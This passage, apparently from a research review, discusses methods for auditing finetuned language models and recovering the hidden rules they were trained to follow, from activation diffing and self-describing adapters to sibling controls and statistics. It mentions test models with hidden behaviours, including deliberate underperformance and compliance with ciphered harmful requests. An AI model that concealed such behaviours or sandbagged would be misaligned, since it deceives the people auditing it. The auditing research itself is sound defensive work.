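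One model had learned more than a subject. Training on lists of numbers had given it a love of cats, and the agent discovered this without sending a single prompt. A liking for cats can show up as the same shift in the activations whatever the model reads. The used-car rule is different, because its effect depends on the car. Suppose finetuning changes the activation just before the model's answer by

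D(x) = m + s · c(x) · u

where m is a constant shift, u is a direction that makes yes more likely, and c(x) is +1 for a used car and −1 for a new one. The sign s is +1 in a model that approves used cars and −1 in a model that approves new ones. If half the cars are used, c(x) averages zero, and the average difference is m for both models. On text that doesn't mention cars, there is no c(x) at all. Real networks are messier than this, but the example shows why an average over unrelated text favours the topic. The direction of the rule is in s, and averaging removes it.

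More elaborate versions have the same limit if they start from the same average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one that estimates how the difference would affect the model's final layer, then converts that effect into words. This may give clearer words, but it can't recover a condition that the averaging removed.

Minder and colleagues suspected that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by always giving cake-related words a higher probability. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along m with the base model's. Three models then predicted their finetuning documents worse, as expected. Two of them also predicted ordinary text better, but the result for the third was unclear because replacing almost any part of its activations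 did some harm. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) sets out a similar test for models that process images and text. It subtracts the trace of one field of training and compares the effect with that of subtracting a random direction or the average trace of other fields, to check whether any disturbance of that size would do the same.

Mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing the false facts and added up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding just 4,000 weakened the trace substantially, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged more than 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace almost vanished with the first 4,000, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

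Karvonen and colleagues gave the same kind of differences to their activation oracles. The six target models had learned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and half of their training data was ordinary chat. Although the oracle had never trained on activation differences, it scored about 2 out of 5 on average, level with the Activation Difference Lens and slightly ahead of the black-box methods. A score of 2 meant the agent using the oracle had identified the field of the training data.

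A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model more generally. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that this was possible for most of the six models, which behaved normally outside their own field but still gave bad advice within it. "Recommends reckless investments when asked about money" would have accurately described one of them, and a rubric that gave extra credit for that description would have tested more than whether the topic was identified.

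### Recovering the training text

Diffing can recover far more detail than a topic, and it doesn't need activations. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, introduced Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which uses only the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. The models receive almost nothing to continue, just an empty string or a word such as "The" or "In", without the markers that normally indicate a chat. At each step, the method picks the next token from adjusted probabilities:

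log p(token) = (1 + β) · log p_ft(token) − β · log p_base(token) + constant

With the default β = 1, a token's weight is proportional to p_ft² / p_base. Suppose that after "The", the finetuned model gives "car" a probability of 10% and the base model gives it 1%, while both give "first" 40%. Then "car" gets a weight of 0.1² / 0.01 = 1, and "first" gets 0.4² / 0.4 = 0.4. The finetuned model alone would produce "first" four times as often as "car", but the method produces "car" 2.5 times as often as "first". To avoid nonsense, the method excludes any token whose probability under the finetuned model is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

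Brzozowski and colleagues tested this on 20 of the models finetuned on false documents. A language model read 50 generated texts per model and summarised what the finetuning data contained. For 16 of the models, the summary scored at least 4 out of 5, which required two or more specific names, numbers or mechanisms. For example, the method recovered a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval, including a 12–0 committee vote and a 37% reduction in patients' decline. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same scale. Subtracting the base model helped most with the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, raising the average score from 1.82 to 3.49.

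The generated texts also kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one set, the chair of a drug committee in another and an expert on Roman concrete in a third. She doesn't exist, and nobody had meant to teach the models about her. The language model that wrote the training documents had used her name repeatedly. In four of the five sets, her name appears in 25% to 56% of the training documents and 14% to 48% of the generated texts. In the cake set, it appears in only 0.5% of the training documents but 49% of the generated texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the data caused this mismatch, but they couldn't confirm it.

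Dr. Rodriguez's appearance in the recovered text is good evidence that the method recovers text from the weights, since the prompts were nearly empty and nobody was looking for her. It also shows that the method recovers whatever was common in the training data, whether or not it affects how the model answers questions.

Recovering a rule's wording is therefore not enough, even if the wording is exact. Saka's model could recite its rule perfectly and still sorted new examples no better than chance. When training consists of decisions rather than statements, there may be no wording to recover. Brzozowski and colleagues finetuned other models on sets of reasoning problems, and the method got full marks on one set of causal questions with yes-or-no answers. One recovered problem gives the chance of a "candle with wax" for smokers and for nonsmokers, and the question is whether smoking decreases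 that chance. Full marks required the reasoning type, the form of the question and the fact that there were two possible answers, but not how the model chooses between them. By that standard, "yes-or-no purchase advice based on descriptions of cars" would get full marks for every model in Pando that gives advice on cars.

An auditor could still find the rule by looking for a pattern in recovered examples, such as 50 cars with their answers. But once the auditor knows to ask about cars, asking the model about 50 of them would give at least as good evidence, so the method's main contribution would again be the topic. The method might also fail to recover the cars. The reasoning models had learned to predict the questions as well as the answers, but many developers train a model only on its replies. A car model trained that way learns to write yes or no and isn't trained to write descriptions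 of cars.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) use output scores more simply. They run both models on about 1,000 ordinary passages, note the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of the first 30 positions, and find which tokens come up most often. They tried this on a model with 52 false beliefs about reward models, and the frequent tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. One token was "chocolate", and the model believed that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Another was "Kotlin", a programming language, and the model believed that reward models penalise a certain feature of Kotlin code. The tokens alone don't show which belief was about a preference and which was about a penalty. Some other tokens, such as "math" and "Tech", are so broad that they may have matched one of the 52 beliefs by chance.

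### Training a model to describe its own changes

A method that produces sentences could in principle state the whole rule. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe how finetuning had changed them, a method they call diff interpretation tuning. They first made 4,760 finetuned copies of a model, each with its own hidden topic. One copy worked basketball into its answers, but only if the user's message began with a code starting with 432.

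They then trained a single LoRA add-on, A, that fits onto any of the copies. For copy M_i with topic y_i, training adjusts A to make the right answer to a fixed question q more likely:

L(A) = −(1/n) · Σ log P(y_i | q, M_i with A attached)

The question was always "What topic were you trained on?" Goel and colleagues trained the add-on on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, whose topics it had never encountered. On Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. Without the add-on, they averaged 1.21, and guesses based on the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The add-on did about as well as guesses based on replies to 20 questions that included the secret code.

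Every training copy had a rank-1 change, the smallest kind of LoRA, in which B is a single column and A is a single row. The add-on also worked well on higher-rank changes. On copies whose finetuning had changed all the weights, it still worked well for Gemma3-4B but less well for Qwen3-4B. These results make it unlikely that the add-on had only learned a quirk of rank-1 changes.

The training examples show that each copy has exactly one hidden topic, that the answer is a short name, and that the question never varies. They don't reveal the topic of a new copy, so a score of 4.76 is good evidence that the add-on gets the topic from the finetuned weights. But the add-on had learned only to recover topics. Goel and colleagues trained a second add-on to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored 4.22. When they swapped the tasks, the topic add-on scored 1.25 on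 headlines and the headline add-on scored 1.22 on topics.

The add-on also had to find only the topic, which is half of each rule. In the example, the full rule is to mention basketball if the message starts with the right code. When Goel and colleagues trained add-ons to report the code instead, the add-ons got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. Guessing three digits at random would average about half a correct answer over all 500 attempts, so the add-ons did no better than chance. Goel and colleagues suggest that the condition may be harder to find in principle, because a network can recognise an input without an easy way to work backwards to it. A car's condition is one of ten named fields, which should be easier to find than an arbitrary number, but their experiment doesn't test rules of that kind.

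In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger models and a much wider range of behaviours. They built nearly 700 models for training, including some that follow decision rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. To remove some of the giveaways, they edited explicit mentions of the decision rule out of the replies and added examples in which a similar but wrong trigger gets a normal reply. An agent using their adapter identified the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs on AuditBench, six percentage points more than with the next-best tool in their comparison.

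The adapter still had trouble reporting the conditions under which a rule applies. Some of the test models complied with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often reported this compliance but never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues point out that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. Other rules may pose the same problem, because a rule's condition is usually in the input and the reaction is in the output.

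The adapter also produced false positives. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of replies from two models that deliberately underperform and in 15.8% of replies from comparable models that don't. When Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the base model, it tended to report behaviours from its own training examples. An adapter trained on thousands of car rules might likewise report a plausible car rule for a model that has none.

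### A flaw in test models or a useful signal

Minder and colleagues see the topic traces mainly as a flaw in the models that researchers build for testing. They found that ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, leaves little or no readable trace. A method that works on a model finetuned only on cakes may therefore fail on a commercial model that learned an unwanted behaviour during broader training. They advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the behaviour.

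Later work suggests that mixing in unrelated data isn't a dependable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They compared activation oracles on eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on an added, equal amount of unrelated data. Mixing lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two pairs, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that mixing chat data into a cake model's training even made its activations less natural.

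Quirks were harder to detect in models that learned them through distillation. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model from a different family on replies written by a model with the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. The researchers suggest that a student learns the quirk from ordinary-looking replies and is never trained on the odd, artificial texts used to train its teacher. If so, some of what the tools detected in the teachers was the style of the training texts rather than the behaviour.

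Kocher and colleagues are more positive about the traces and recommend their method as one of the first steps in any audit. Their argument is persuasive, because someone checking a general-purpose assistant has no reason to ask it about used cars until they learn that its last round of training was full of them. Their method also found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every level of mixing they tried, up to two ordinary documents for each one on the topic. Companies also often adapt models to a single field, and Minder and colleagues found weaker but still partly readable traces in such models.

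A trace of the training topic can help an auditor, but it can also inflate a method's score in a test of rule recovery. The simplest remedy is to disclose at the start, for every method including the black-box ones, that the model gives advice on buying cars, so that discovering this earns no credit. Graders can also score the parts of an answer separately. For models that play Taboo, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts descriptions that contain the secret word separately from those with words such as "hint" or "secret", which show only that the model is concealing something.

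### Sibling models with different rules

The most direct way to separate the topic from the rule is to train sibling models, which start from the same base model and read the same inputs but learn different answers. For the car rule, a tester would reuse the 100,000 descriptions in the same order and with the same settings. One sibling learns to approve used cars, another new cars, and a third any car under $52,500. A fourth gets random answers, so it has no rule to learn. The training data for all four share the same topic, vocabulary and format.

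The table shows whether a method could tell two siblings apart, depending on how much it can find.

| Siblings compared | Finds only the topic | Finds the deciding field | Finds the full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if used, yes if new | No | No | Yes |
| Yes if used, yes if under $52,500 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes if used, random answers | No | Yes | Yes |

A tester can score a method by giving it two unlabelled siblings and their two rules, then checking whether it matches each rule to the right model. A method that finds only the topic would perform at chance, matching ten independent pairs correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. A method that finds only the deciding field would also perform at chance on siblings with opposite rules, but it would succeed on siblings whose rules use different fields. The test would also expose tools like the logit lens, whose field scores in Pando barely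 depended on the rule.

Siblings with opposite rules disagree about every car, so a tool could infer the rule from the text and the answer the model is about to give. When siblings use different fields, the tool can't infer the rule this way on cars where both give the same answer. A thorough test needs opposite-rule pairs to check the direction of the rule and different-field pairs to keep the answer from revealing it.

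Testers can also subtract one sibling's activations from the other's instead of using the base model, which Szablewski and colleagues call sibling diffing. In the simplified formula, the constant shift then cancels along with the topic:

D_used(x) − D_new(x) = 2 · c(x) · u

The result still averages zero over an even mix of cars, so the tester has to average the used and new cars separately.

Some published experiments include partial versions of this control. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies three models finetuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and a fourth finetuned on good medical advice. The fourth model controls for the medical topic but not for finance or extreme sports. Kane and colleagues came closer with their five pairs of models. Both models in each pair trained on the same user requests, but only one learned to misbehave.

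The test on AuditBench models lacked such a sibling. For the model that opposes AI regulation, the test used examples that dismiss internal safety checks and call for rapid deployment of powerful AI. The model learned to write this way more readily than the unmodified Qwen3-14B did. This may be because of its hidden attitude or because it had practice writing about AI policy. Running the same test on a sibling finetuned on balanced discussions of AI regulation would help tell these explanations apart.

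Testers can also keep the rule and change the topic. Suppose one model approves only used cars and another approves only used phones. If a method reports a preference for used goods in both, it is detecting something other than the training topic. Testers should then run the method on the sibling model trained on random answers. If it reports "yes if used" there too, they have little reason to think it found the rule in the other models.

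## Scoring the test and reading the result

A tester needs to score the tool, its controls and any rival methods with the same metric. Pando's held-out accuracy suits this because it measures how well a reported rule predicts the target model's decisions on inputs that no method used to infer the rule.

### Agreement with the model

Scoring against the planted rule can penalise a correct report, as with the model that learned a cut-off of 2012 instead of 2013. Suppose another model was trained to approve only used cars, but also learned to approve new cars under $9,000. If half the cars are new and prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000, the model departs from the planted rule on about 2% of cars.

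| Reported rule | Agreement with the planted rule | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes if used | 100% | 98% |
| Yes if used or under $9,000 | 98% | 100% |

A two-point gap is easy to miss. To make it visible, the tester can run the model on 10,000 cars, collect the 200 or so where it breaks the planted rule, and report agreement on those separately. The short rule will then match the model on none of them (0%) and the longer rule on all of them (100%).

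Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, report both kinds of score for real classifiers. They finetuned small language models to sort texts by qualities such as toxicity, formality and sarcasm, then tried to describe each classifier with a short rule. Their method uses the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens, to turn activations into words. It picks the 16 words whose presence best separates the classifier's answers, then fits a weight to each so that the total imitates those answers. These are the results for three of the nine tasks, in per cent:

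| Task | Classifier's accuracy | Rule's accuracy | Rule's agreement with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 85.5 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Hate speech | 62.2 | 52.3 | 66.0 |
| Sarcasm | 88.8 | 73.8 | 75.0 |

On toxicity, the rule and the classifier disagree on almost one text in ten, even though the rule is nearly as accurate. On hate speech, the rule's accuracy of 52.3% understates how well it matches the classifier, because the classifier itself is often wrong. For a larger classifier of film reviews, the rule matched the correct labels slightly more often (89.2%) than it matched the classifier (88.5%).

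Even high agreement may show only that both the rule and the model are good at the task. Gao and colleagues checked this by keeping the same 16 words and refitting the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's answers. Across six yes-or-no tasks, this control agreed with the classifier 88.7% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the original rule. The classifiers' mistakes should distinguish the two rules better, because the control was not fitted to reproduce them. On the 281 test texts that the classifiers got wrong, the original rule gave the classifier's answer 66.2% of the time and the control 63.7%, a difference of only seven texts.

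So there is little evidence that fitting the weights to the classifier captured its particular mistakes. The words may already capture them, since they come from the classifier's activations and would reflect any misreading of the text. A rule built from 16 words that appear in the text matched only 50.9% of the mistakes.

That literal-word rule is a weak text-only predictor, though. Gao and colleagues also trained a small text model (33 million parameters) to imitate the classifiers' output probabilities. Without receiving any activations, it agreed with the classifiers 92.8% of the time, four points more than the readable rule. This doesn't make the readable rule useless, since the text model needed about 1,000 to 2,000 training texts per task, but a high agreement score doesn't require looking inside the model.

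Changing one part of an input at a time gives a sharper test of a rule. For each text, Gao and colleagues found the word that contributed most to the rule's prediction and deleted the parts of the text where the lens had detected it. The classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted 60.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% when they deleted the same number of random words. This is easier with cars, because a tester can change "used" to "new" and keep the other nine fields the same. Changing only one field matters most when fields are correlated, for example when most of the used cars in a test are also cheap.

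### Fair scores for verbalizers

A yes-or-no test can make a verbalizer look worse than it is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an oracle that had to detect from activations whether a model was flattering the user. Its accuracy was 0.50, no better than a coin flip, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But its AUROC, which depends only on how it ranks the cases, was 0.83, because it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was right, though not high enough to change the answer. AUROC also varied less with the wording of the question, so the researchers recommend it for tests of this kind. If an audit needs definite answers, the tester can set the cut-off using models that aren't in the test.

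Giving a verbalizer too few activations also lowers its score, as the test on explaining backtracking showed. The researchers found that false details became steadily rarer as they supplied more activations, and they recommend using at least 20.

Sampling several answers to the same question can show which ones to trust. On Taboo, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were right. When the oracle answered each item ten times, at least eight answers agreed on 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of the answers to those items were right. Keeping only those items reduces coverage, so the oracle gives a right answer for only 0.194 × 0.943 = 18.3% of all items.

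Agreement between samples measures consistency and can't show where an answer came from. A verbalizer that reports "yes if used" for every car model will give the same answer in all ten samples. The tester should therefore apply the same agreement filter to the control runs and check whether the confident answers disappear there.

Repeated sampling can also inflate a score. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* uses two hit rates for secret words. One is the share of individual descriptions that contain the word, and the other counts a success if any of four descriptions does. If a word turns up by chance in 20% of descriptions, the any-of-four rate is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. Szablewski and colleagues estimate such background rates by applying the judge that detects one quirk, such as a preference for Italian food, to models trained to have a different quirk, where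 any detection is a false positive.

### Why the trained model is the unit

One car model's judgments of 10,000 cars count as one test of a recovery method, not 10,000. A tool that reports "yes if used" by a lucky guess will predict nearly all 10,000 answers correctly. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls the mistake of counting such results separately pseudoreplication. Its example is a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and takes the sample size to be a million, when the run is "one experimental unit, observed a million times". The remedy is to summarise each independent run by one number and calculate the uncertainty from those numbers. In a recovery test, that number is a method's agreement with one trained model.

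Zhong and colleagues calculate Pando's intervals this way. For models without explanations, the queries alone gave an average accuracy of 75.0% over 240 models, with a 90% interval of ±2.3 points. Each model had 90 held-out cars, films or requests, which makes 21,600 predictions. Treating those predictions as independent would give an interval of about ±0.5 points, which is nearly five times too narrow.

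Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at tests in which several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

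Testing each model on more inputs adds little precision. Pando's interval implies that accuracy varied between models with a standard deviation of about 22 points. The random choice of 90 inputs per model contributes a standard deviation of at most 4.6 points. Because variances add, using 1,000 inputs per model would still leave a total standard deviation of between 21 and 22 points.

Separately trained models may not be fully independent either. Torrielli and colleagues read secret words at many positions, but from only twelve finetuned models. Szablewski and colleagues got much the same interpretability scores when they retrained models with the same quirk on reshuffled data, but the scores often changed a lot when they changed the training method, the source of the data or the base model. Twenty copies of the used-car model that differ only in their random seed are therefore closer to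 one test than to twenty. Models trained on different rules make better replicates, and a claim about finetuned models in general also requires models trained in different ways. Szablewski and colleagues advise against treating any single model's result as meaningful.

If the tool has a trained part, such as a probe, the tester also has to exclude some models entirely from its training data, because a probe can learn to recognise a particular checkpoint.

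### How many models a test needs

Two methods should work on the same models, so that the tester can subtract one score from the other for each model. Some rules are hard for every method, and subtracting removes much of that variation. Miller gives a formula for the number of benchmark questions needed to compare two language models. With trained models in place of questions, and one score per method for each model, it becomes

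n = (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / δ²

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and δ is the smallest average gain worth detecting. The value z₁ = 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ = 0.84 to a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gain of δ if it exists. To detect a gain of four points:

- If s is 20 points, n = 2.8² × 20² / 4² = 196 models.
- If s is 10 points, n = 2.8² × 10² / 4² = 49 models.

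The size of s depends on how closely the two methods' scores rise and fall together. If each varies by 22 points between models and their correlation is r, then

s = 22 · √(2(1 − r))

A correlation of 0.59 gives an s of about 20, and reducing s to 10 takes a correlation of 0.90. A tester who used separate models for each method would lose the benefit of pairing and need about 474 models per method.

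By this measure, Pando is about the right size. If s is 20, its 240 models per type of explanation are enough to detect a gain of 3.6 points, and RelP beat the queries alone by between 3.7 and 6.4 points. With 56 models and the same s, AuditBench could reliably detect only gaps of about 7.5 points or more. The gap would have to be even larger if its four versions of each behaviour tend to succeed or fail together.

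These calculations assume that the tester chose the comparison in advance. Suppose somebody tries 20 useless tools, or one useless tool with 20 combinations of layer and prompt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one appears significantly better than the baseline is about 1 − 0.975²⁰ = 40%. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, not only the ones a researcher wants to report. One of its methods, Holm's procedure, requires the best of the 20 results to have a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Choosing the layer and prompt on a separate set of models avoids most of the problem. Krishnamachari also recommends choosing one main measure before the experiment and keeping to it.

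### A complete test with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester has 200 car models, each of which decides by a single field and follows its rule on 98% of cars. Numeric fields split near the middle, so there are 20 possible rules, including "yes if used". Each model has a sibling, trained on the same cars, whose rule uses a different field. Every method is told that the models judge cars by one field, and each works from the same three car descriptions. The tester then compares five runs:

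- The tool receives the finetuned model's activations on the three descriptions.
- The tool receives the base model's activations on the same descriptions.
- A text-only reader receives the descriptions and nothing else.
- A questioner receives the descriptions and the finetuned model's answer to each.
- The tool receives the sibling's activations, but the tester scores the rule it reports against the original model's decisions.

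A correct rule agrees with the model on 98% of new cars. A rule about some other field agrees on about 50%, because two unrelated even splits match half the time. If a method finds the right rule for k of the 200 models and otherwise names a wrong field, its average score is therefore

(98k + 50(200 − k)) / 200

The table gives the average scores, in per cent, for three imaginary tools.

| Run | Tool that reads the rule | Tool that always reports "yes if used" | Tool that infers the rule from answers |
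|---|---|---|---|
| Tool on the finetuned model | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Tool on the base model | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Text-only reader | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Questioner with the same three cars | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Tool on the sibling | 50 | 80 | 50 |

The questioner's 68% is about what careful reasoning can achieve with three answers. Each of the other nine fields has a one in four chance of fitting all three answers in one direction or the other. Someone who picks at random among the rules that still fit will be right about 38% of the time, or for roughly 75 of the 200 models. Scoring 98% on those models and 50% on the other 125 gives an average of (98 × 75 + 50 × 125) / 200 = 68%.

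The tool that reads the rule gets 125 models right, so its score is (98 × 125 + 50 × 75) / 200 = 80. It leads the questioner by 12 points and the other three runs by 30. To find the uncertainty in the 12-point lead, suppose the tool alone is right about 80 models, the questioner alone is right about 30, and both are right or both wrong about the rest. The difference in score is +48 points for each of the 80 and −48 for each of the 30, so the average is 48 × (80 − 30) / 200 = 12. The standard deviation of the differences is about 34 points, the standard error is 34 / √200 = 2.4, and the 95% interval is about 7 to 17 points.

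This pattern supports recovery from the weights. The base model read the same text, so neither the text nor the tool's general knowledge explains the lead. The sibling was trained on the same topic but gave a different result. The tester should also score the sibling's reported rules against the sibling's own decisions and expect about 80% again. Since the claim requires the tool to beat all four comparison runs, the tester doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons.

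The result still depends on the query budget. With ten answers instead of three, a questioner who knew the 20 possible rules would find the right one about 99% of the time. The tool's only advantage is that it needs fewer queries.

The tool that always reports "yes if used" also scores 80%, because in its version of the test 125 of the 200 models happen to have that rule. It beats the text-only reader by 30 points and the questioner by 12, the same margins as the tool that reads the rule. A paper that reported only those comparisons would look just as convincing. The tool's gains over the base model and the sibling are both 80 − 80 = 0, because it gives the same report whatever activations it receives. Choosing the rules at random and evenly would have prevented the high score, since reporting the same rule every time would then average 50%.

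The tool that infers the rule from answers is harder to detect. It recovers the three descriptions and the three upcoming answers from the activations, then works out a rule that fits them, as the questioner does. It beats the base model, the text-only reader and the sibling by 18 points each, and fails only the comparison with the questioner, where its gain is 68 − 68 = 0. The only information it got from the finetuned model was the three answers, which anyone could have read.

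An average gain of zero doesn't prove that the activations added nothing. If the tool and the questioner each succeed alone on 47 models, the 95% interval is about 4.6 points either way, so there could still be a small real gain. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles this by fixing equivalence bounds in advance, which are the largest differences the researchers will treat as zero. With bounds of three points either way, this test would need about 460 models for the interval to fit inside them.

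### A checklist for published claims

- Does the finetuned model follow the rule on new inputs when nothing in the prompt states or illustrates it, and does the base model fail to?
- Does the score measure agreement with the model's own decisions, with its mistakes reported separately?
- Did the researchers run the same tool, on the same prompts, with the base model and with a sibling that learned another rule?
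- Did a text-only reader get all the text that could have influenced the activations, and as many attempts as the tool?
- Did a questioner get the same number of queries, and did anyone try several ways of asking?
- Did the researchers choose the rules at random, and keep the test models out of the tool's training data?
- How many separately trained models does the result cover, and does the interval reflect the variation between them?
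- How many tools, layers and prompts did the researchers try before settling on the ones they report?
- Do they show where the method fails?
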